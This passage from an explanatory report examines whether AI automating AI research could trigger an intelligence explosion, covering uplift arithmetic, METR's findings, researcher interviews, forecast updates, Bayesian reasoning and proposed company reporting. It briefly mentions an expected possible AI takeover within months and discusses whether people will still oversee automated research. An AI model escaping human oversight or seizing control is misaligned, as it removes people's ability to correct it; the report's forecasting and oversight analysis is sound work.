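If uplift stopped growing at ten, the pace would gradually return to its old level, even though every researcher would still be ten times as productive as before. If uplift kept growing by 50% a year, the pace would fall from double to about 1.5 times its old level. For an early explosion, uplift would have to grow faster each time progress sped up, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is meant to detect this kind of feedback.

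These calculations leave out the chips that experiments need. If chips and labour matter equally, and the supply of chips grows as fast as OpenAI's research computing recently did, uplift would have to grow nearly ninefold a year to maintain a doubled pace. Extra computing could substitute for some of that uplift. Kwa says computing is tripling every year, which may keep progress fast even if the AI feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

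Anthropic's code figures give a rough idea of how fast uplift has been growing. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Under Kwa's square-root rule, the first increase implies that uplift was growing 5.4-fold a year, easily enough to maintain a doubled pace if chips are not a constraint. The second increase implies only 1.9-fold growth, which is too little. But Kwa suggests the last figure may cover only about the first half of the quarter. In that case, uplift grew about 2.4-fold a year, almost exactly the break-even rate.

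## Forecasts, and the observations that should change them

Within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters had moved their dates for superhuman AI earlier. Forecast dates had already moved much earlier since 2023, when a survey asked thousands of AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, their median estimate was a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. Their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%.

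### What AI researchers expect, and why they disagree

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and which milestones would show that one was coming.

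Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes a better programming assistant, then does parts of a research project by itself, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Researchers at leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data.

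Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that even experts struggle to tell in advance which idea will change a field. Models tend to learn what is typical of their data, but the most valuable ideas are exceptional. A professor, however, described AI research as largely a huge search through possible settings, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. If the professor is right, AI companies mainly need more computing power and a reliable way to score the results. If the student is right, AI could do nearly all the coding and people would still have to find the good ideas, which is the part that limits progress.

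There are reasons to distrust both companies and universities on this question. Company researchers see unreleased models, and some said they had been persuaded by years of watching sceptics be wrong. But companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

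The study is more useful for its arguments than for its percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the proportion among all AI researchers could be much lower. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies.

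### The forecasts that followed METR's report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. On 10 November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress a lot. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

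Less than three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

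They checked the new forecast in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
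| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or people's reports of their own productivity, so a single error could shift several dates. Davidson's model also assumes the disputed feedback loop.

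The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of METR's time horizons. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they found serious weaknesses in using time horizons to forecast. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

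They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimated how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles. If one doubling raises the uplift from 1.5 to 2, the next three raise it to 3, 5 and 9. Coding uplift is closer to what we want to know than a time horizon is, but the extrapolation is only as good as the uplift estimates, which vary enormously.

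The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But according to METR's report, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Progress on most measures may have been slower than the scenario predicted while AI's contribution to research grew faster.

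Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report, and asks why they needed it to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

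Chan and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizons and tentatively expect AI to complete AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The latest figures fit that date. A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, in June 2028. Like the other forecasts, this one depends on METR's tasks being a good guide to real research.

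In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

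Their view is compatible with a forecast of rapid progress in capabilities. AI could beat experts at most tasks in 2028, and hospitals could still take ten years to reorganise around it. The organisations that matter for an intelligence explosion are a few AI companies, which have unusually strong reasons to change quickly. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore only weak evidence against an explosion. Poor results on open-ended tasks are much stronger evidence, because AI research includes such tasks.

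Forecasts of faster AI progress have recently been more accurate than slower ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect what they predicted within 6 months to take 6 to 18.

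If we stretch the AI Futures Project's dates in the same way, something predicted to be a year away would take one to three years. But Todd mostly scored the continuation of trends that were already fast. An intelligence explosion would require a trend to accelerate and keep accelerating, and nobody has a track record of predicting that for AI.

### How far an observation should move a belief

The estimates of how much Deep Blue's victory should have changed anyone's mind came from a calculation with odds. A 10% chance of an explosion is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To account for new evidence, we multiply the first number by how many times more likely the evidence is if an explosion is near than if it isn't. If the evidence is twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 9, which is 2/11, or 18%. If it is ten times as likely, they become 10 to 9, or 53%. Even astonishing evidence leaves the odds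 the same if it is equally likely either way.

The same arithmetic shows why several forecasts based on one report should not count as several pieces of evidence. Suppose five forecasters each say that new evidence has doubled their odds. If each has separate evidence, a reader who started at 1 to 9 should double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or 78%. If they all read the same METR report, the reader should double the odds only once, to 2 to 9, or 18%. The right answer for November 2026 is somewhere in between, because the forecasters also considered other evidence, but it is probably closer to 18%.

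A surprising measurement may also be wrong. Suppose METR had a 70% chance of reporting a speedup this large if it was real, and a 15% chance if it wasn't. Someone who trusted the AI Futures Project's August model would have given the speedup a 4% chance of being real, and METR's report should raise that only to 16%. Someone who began at 20% should end up at 54%. Accepting METR's figure therefore requires either more confidence in METR than assumed here or less confidence in the August model. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model was wrong, but they couldn't establish why.

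The next table applies the method to five things that might happen within a year, starting from a 10% chance that an explosion is near, meaning within two years. The percentages in the second and third columns are guesses, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Observation | Chance if an explosion is near | Chance if not | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
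| AI proves another celebrated theorem | 99% | 95% | 10% | 2% |
| One usable discovery cuts training costs tenfold | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Repeated cuts arrive faster and faster on the same chips | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
| Generation time halves, with equal gains per round | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| AI matches leading researchers at open-ended AI research | 75% | 15% | 36% | 3% |

#### Another celebrated theorem

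Another famous proof after autumn 2026 would hardly change a forecast, because nearly everyone now expects one. A year without any would change it more, because it would suggest that progress had stalled. The first such proofs were better evidence of general progress, but a forecaster who has already included them can't count them again.

Many milestones lose their value in this way. In 2025, some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of new algorithms would be evidence that automated AI research was close. Both have happened. Another participant was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon and guessed that it was five doublings away, which at four months each would mean spring 2027. At the latest rate, METR's public figure would reach 40 hours around January. This is good evidence that the forecast of steady exponential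 growth was right, but steady growth alone does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

#### A large, usable cut in training cost

A discovery that made training ten times cheaper would be extremely valuable, but it might be only a one-off speedup. The switch to Transformers brought a larger gain than that for a large company, and no self-sustaining loop of improvement followed.

The discovery would show that large gains are still available, whether people or AI made it. If AI made it in a few days with little help, it would also be evidence that AI can do one of the most important parts of research. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that a convincing milestone would be for an AI system to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Testing at that size is better than testing on a smaller, cheaper model, because some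 gains disappear in larger models.

#### Repeated cuts at fixed computing

In an intelligence explosion, each doubling of efficiency should take less time than the one before, even without extra chips. Suppose the first doubling takes 90 days. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the next four would take 68, 52, 40 and 30 days, and anyone with good data would notice the acceleration within a year.

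A weaker loop would be much harder to detect. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling takes only 3.4% less time than the last. If the first doubling took 90 days, the fifth would still take 78, and published estimates of efficiency are far too imprecise to show the difference. A year without observed acceleration would therefore be strong evidence against a fast explosion but only weak evidence against a slow one.

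It would also take several rounds to rule out a growth spurt that stalls once AI has used up the easy savings. If successive doublings took 90, 60, 45, 70 and 110 days, the first three would look like the start of an explosion, but the last two would show that growth was slowing.

The hardest part is keeping the chips fixed, since AI companies keep buying more. A company could get cleaner evidence by limiting one team to the same chips for a year, letting it use whatever AI systems the company had at the time, and recording how quickly the team's methods improved.

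#### Shorter generations

The useful measure is how long a company takes, including the training run, to go from one AI system to a successor that is better at AI research by a fixed amount. The time between releases can shrink without any faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Two releases a year that each gain ten points on an index add up to the same yearly gain as four that each gain five.

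If the time per round fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, the rounds would be shortening as the explosion argument predicts. They would soon stop shortening if only the research got faster, because the training runs would still take as long.

#### Open-ended research

Success here would answer the most common doubt in the interviews, which was whether AI can judge which ideas are worth trying. One participant at a large technology company said an explosion would seem more likely if models got better at evaluating ideas, especially in areas they had not trained on. Another suggested watching whether AI's abilities become more even, since a model that excelled at mathematics but was poor at other things might get stuck.

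The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. An automated system also generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. But when models designed AI evaluations for METR, it found none of them useful, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

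In a fair test, researchers and AI systems would rank a hundred proposed experiments before anyone ran them. The company would then run a random selection, because running only the experiments its staff liked would not show whether the AI was right about the rest. If the AI consistently chose better than the staff, one of the main reasons for expecting a bottleneck would be gone. The sceptics would have good evidence if AI improved at coding for another two years without improving on this test.

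### Experiments that could settle some of the argument

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r include values above and below 1. They think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and simple models, and they propose controlled experiments on the causes of software progress.

Forecasters could measure how much of the progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill say an explosion is less likely if most of it does. By that standard, Patel and Han's small-scale results, in which data mattered more than training recipes, are some evidence against an explosion. Researchers could follow up by letting AI systems choose the training text for a fixed budget and checking whether the gains continue after the first few rounds.

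Another experiment, similar to the one that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare their progress. Suppose progress is proportional to total research effort, and labour and chips contribute to that effort with fixed weights, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction. A team with ten times as many chips should then progress about 4.6 times as fast if chips have two-thirds of the weight, but only about 1.6 times as fast if they have one-fifth.

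| Progress with ten times the chips | Weight of chips | r of 1.9 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times as fast | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 times as fast | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 4.6 times as fast | 0.67 | 0.6 |

The last column starts from their central estimate for language models. On these assumptions, a result above threefold would count against a software intelligence explosion, and a result well below it would support one. A different starting value of r would change the threshold. The experiment would also have to assign teams random amounts of AI labour, because varying only chips couldn't show whether a huge AI workforce would learn to work without them.

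Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well ideas that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Researchers could test fifty ideas at several small sizes, record the gain they predict for each in a much larger run, and then test the predictions at that size. If the predictions were accurate, AI systems could do most of their research with small training runs. If most of the gains shrank or disappeared, the number of large experiments would limit progress, and in that case Whitfill and Wu's data imply no explosion. The largest tests would cost as much as a leading training run, so only a few companies could do them.

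Evidence from past discoveries would be easier to gather. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether most software progress comes from laboratories with a lot of computing power, which would suggest that chips are the main limit, or from the same few researchers wherever they work, which would suggest that talent is. If talent is the main limit, AI with exceptional research ability could speed up progress a great deal. But talented people tend to join companies with many chips, so a study would need to look at people who moved between laboratories with many chips and laboratories with few.

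None of these experiments can reproduce a company with millions of AI researchers. They can show how today's research responds to a little more labour or computing, but the response might change when either grows a thousandfold. Their evidence against an explosion would therefore be most convincing if the gains from adding labour or computing were already shrinking within the range tested.

### What companies could report

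Outsiders can't follow most of these indicators, because AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected them to release it. The usual reasons for keeping it internal were that a release would help competitors and use up scarce chips. Those who expected releases mostly pointed out that the companies need revenue.

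Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report standard data to governments and independent auditors. They say existing rules either don't properly cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. These data would help show how likely an explosion is, whether one has begun, and whether people still oversee the research. The table lists four of the items, with results that would support or undermine the case for an explosion.

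| Data | Would support an explosion | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Doublings take less and less time without more chips | Doublings take longer even as AI does more of the research |
| Share of research contributions made by AI | AI increasingly chooses successful experiments | AI's share stalls at coding and routine checks |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI workers | Progress continues when spending moves from experiments to AI workers | Progress slows after such a move |
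| Time taken by training runs and experiments | Falls without smaller gains per round | Stays long and takes up most of each round |

Efficiency growth would be a good place to start, since it was the most valuable unknown to resolve in Tadepalli's simulations. Companies already have much of the data, and a government or an auditor with a legal right to it would not need a company's permission, which METR needed at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants.

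Good indicators will be hard to maintain. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Companies might also change their behaviour to avoid triggering regulation. If a rule applied once AI wrote 95% of a company's code, for example, the company could keep people writing a few routine files to stay below the threshold. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that making such a red line more concrete also separates it from the risk people care about. These problems are a reason to report several measures together, including some that an auditor checks directly.

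If progress became ten times faster, a report every three months would cover as much progress as two and a half years used to bring, and even a monthly report would cover ten months' worth. Companies would need to start reporting well before progress sped up, to establish a normal rate for comparison and to give people time to respond.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development would make the evidence harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that there won't be a substantial one. If a company stopped training new models for six months, a missed forecast would be weak evidence about the strength of the feedback loop. Reports should therefore record pauses and changes in computing budgets, so that forecasters can tell whether progress slowed because good ideas ran out or because people chose to stop.
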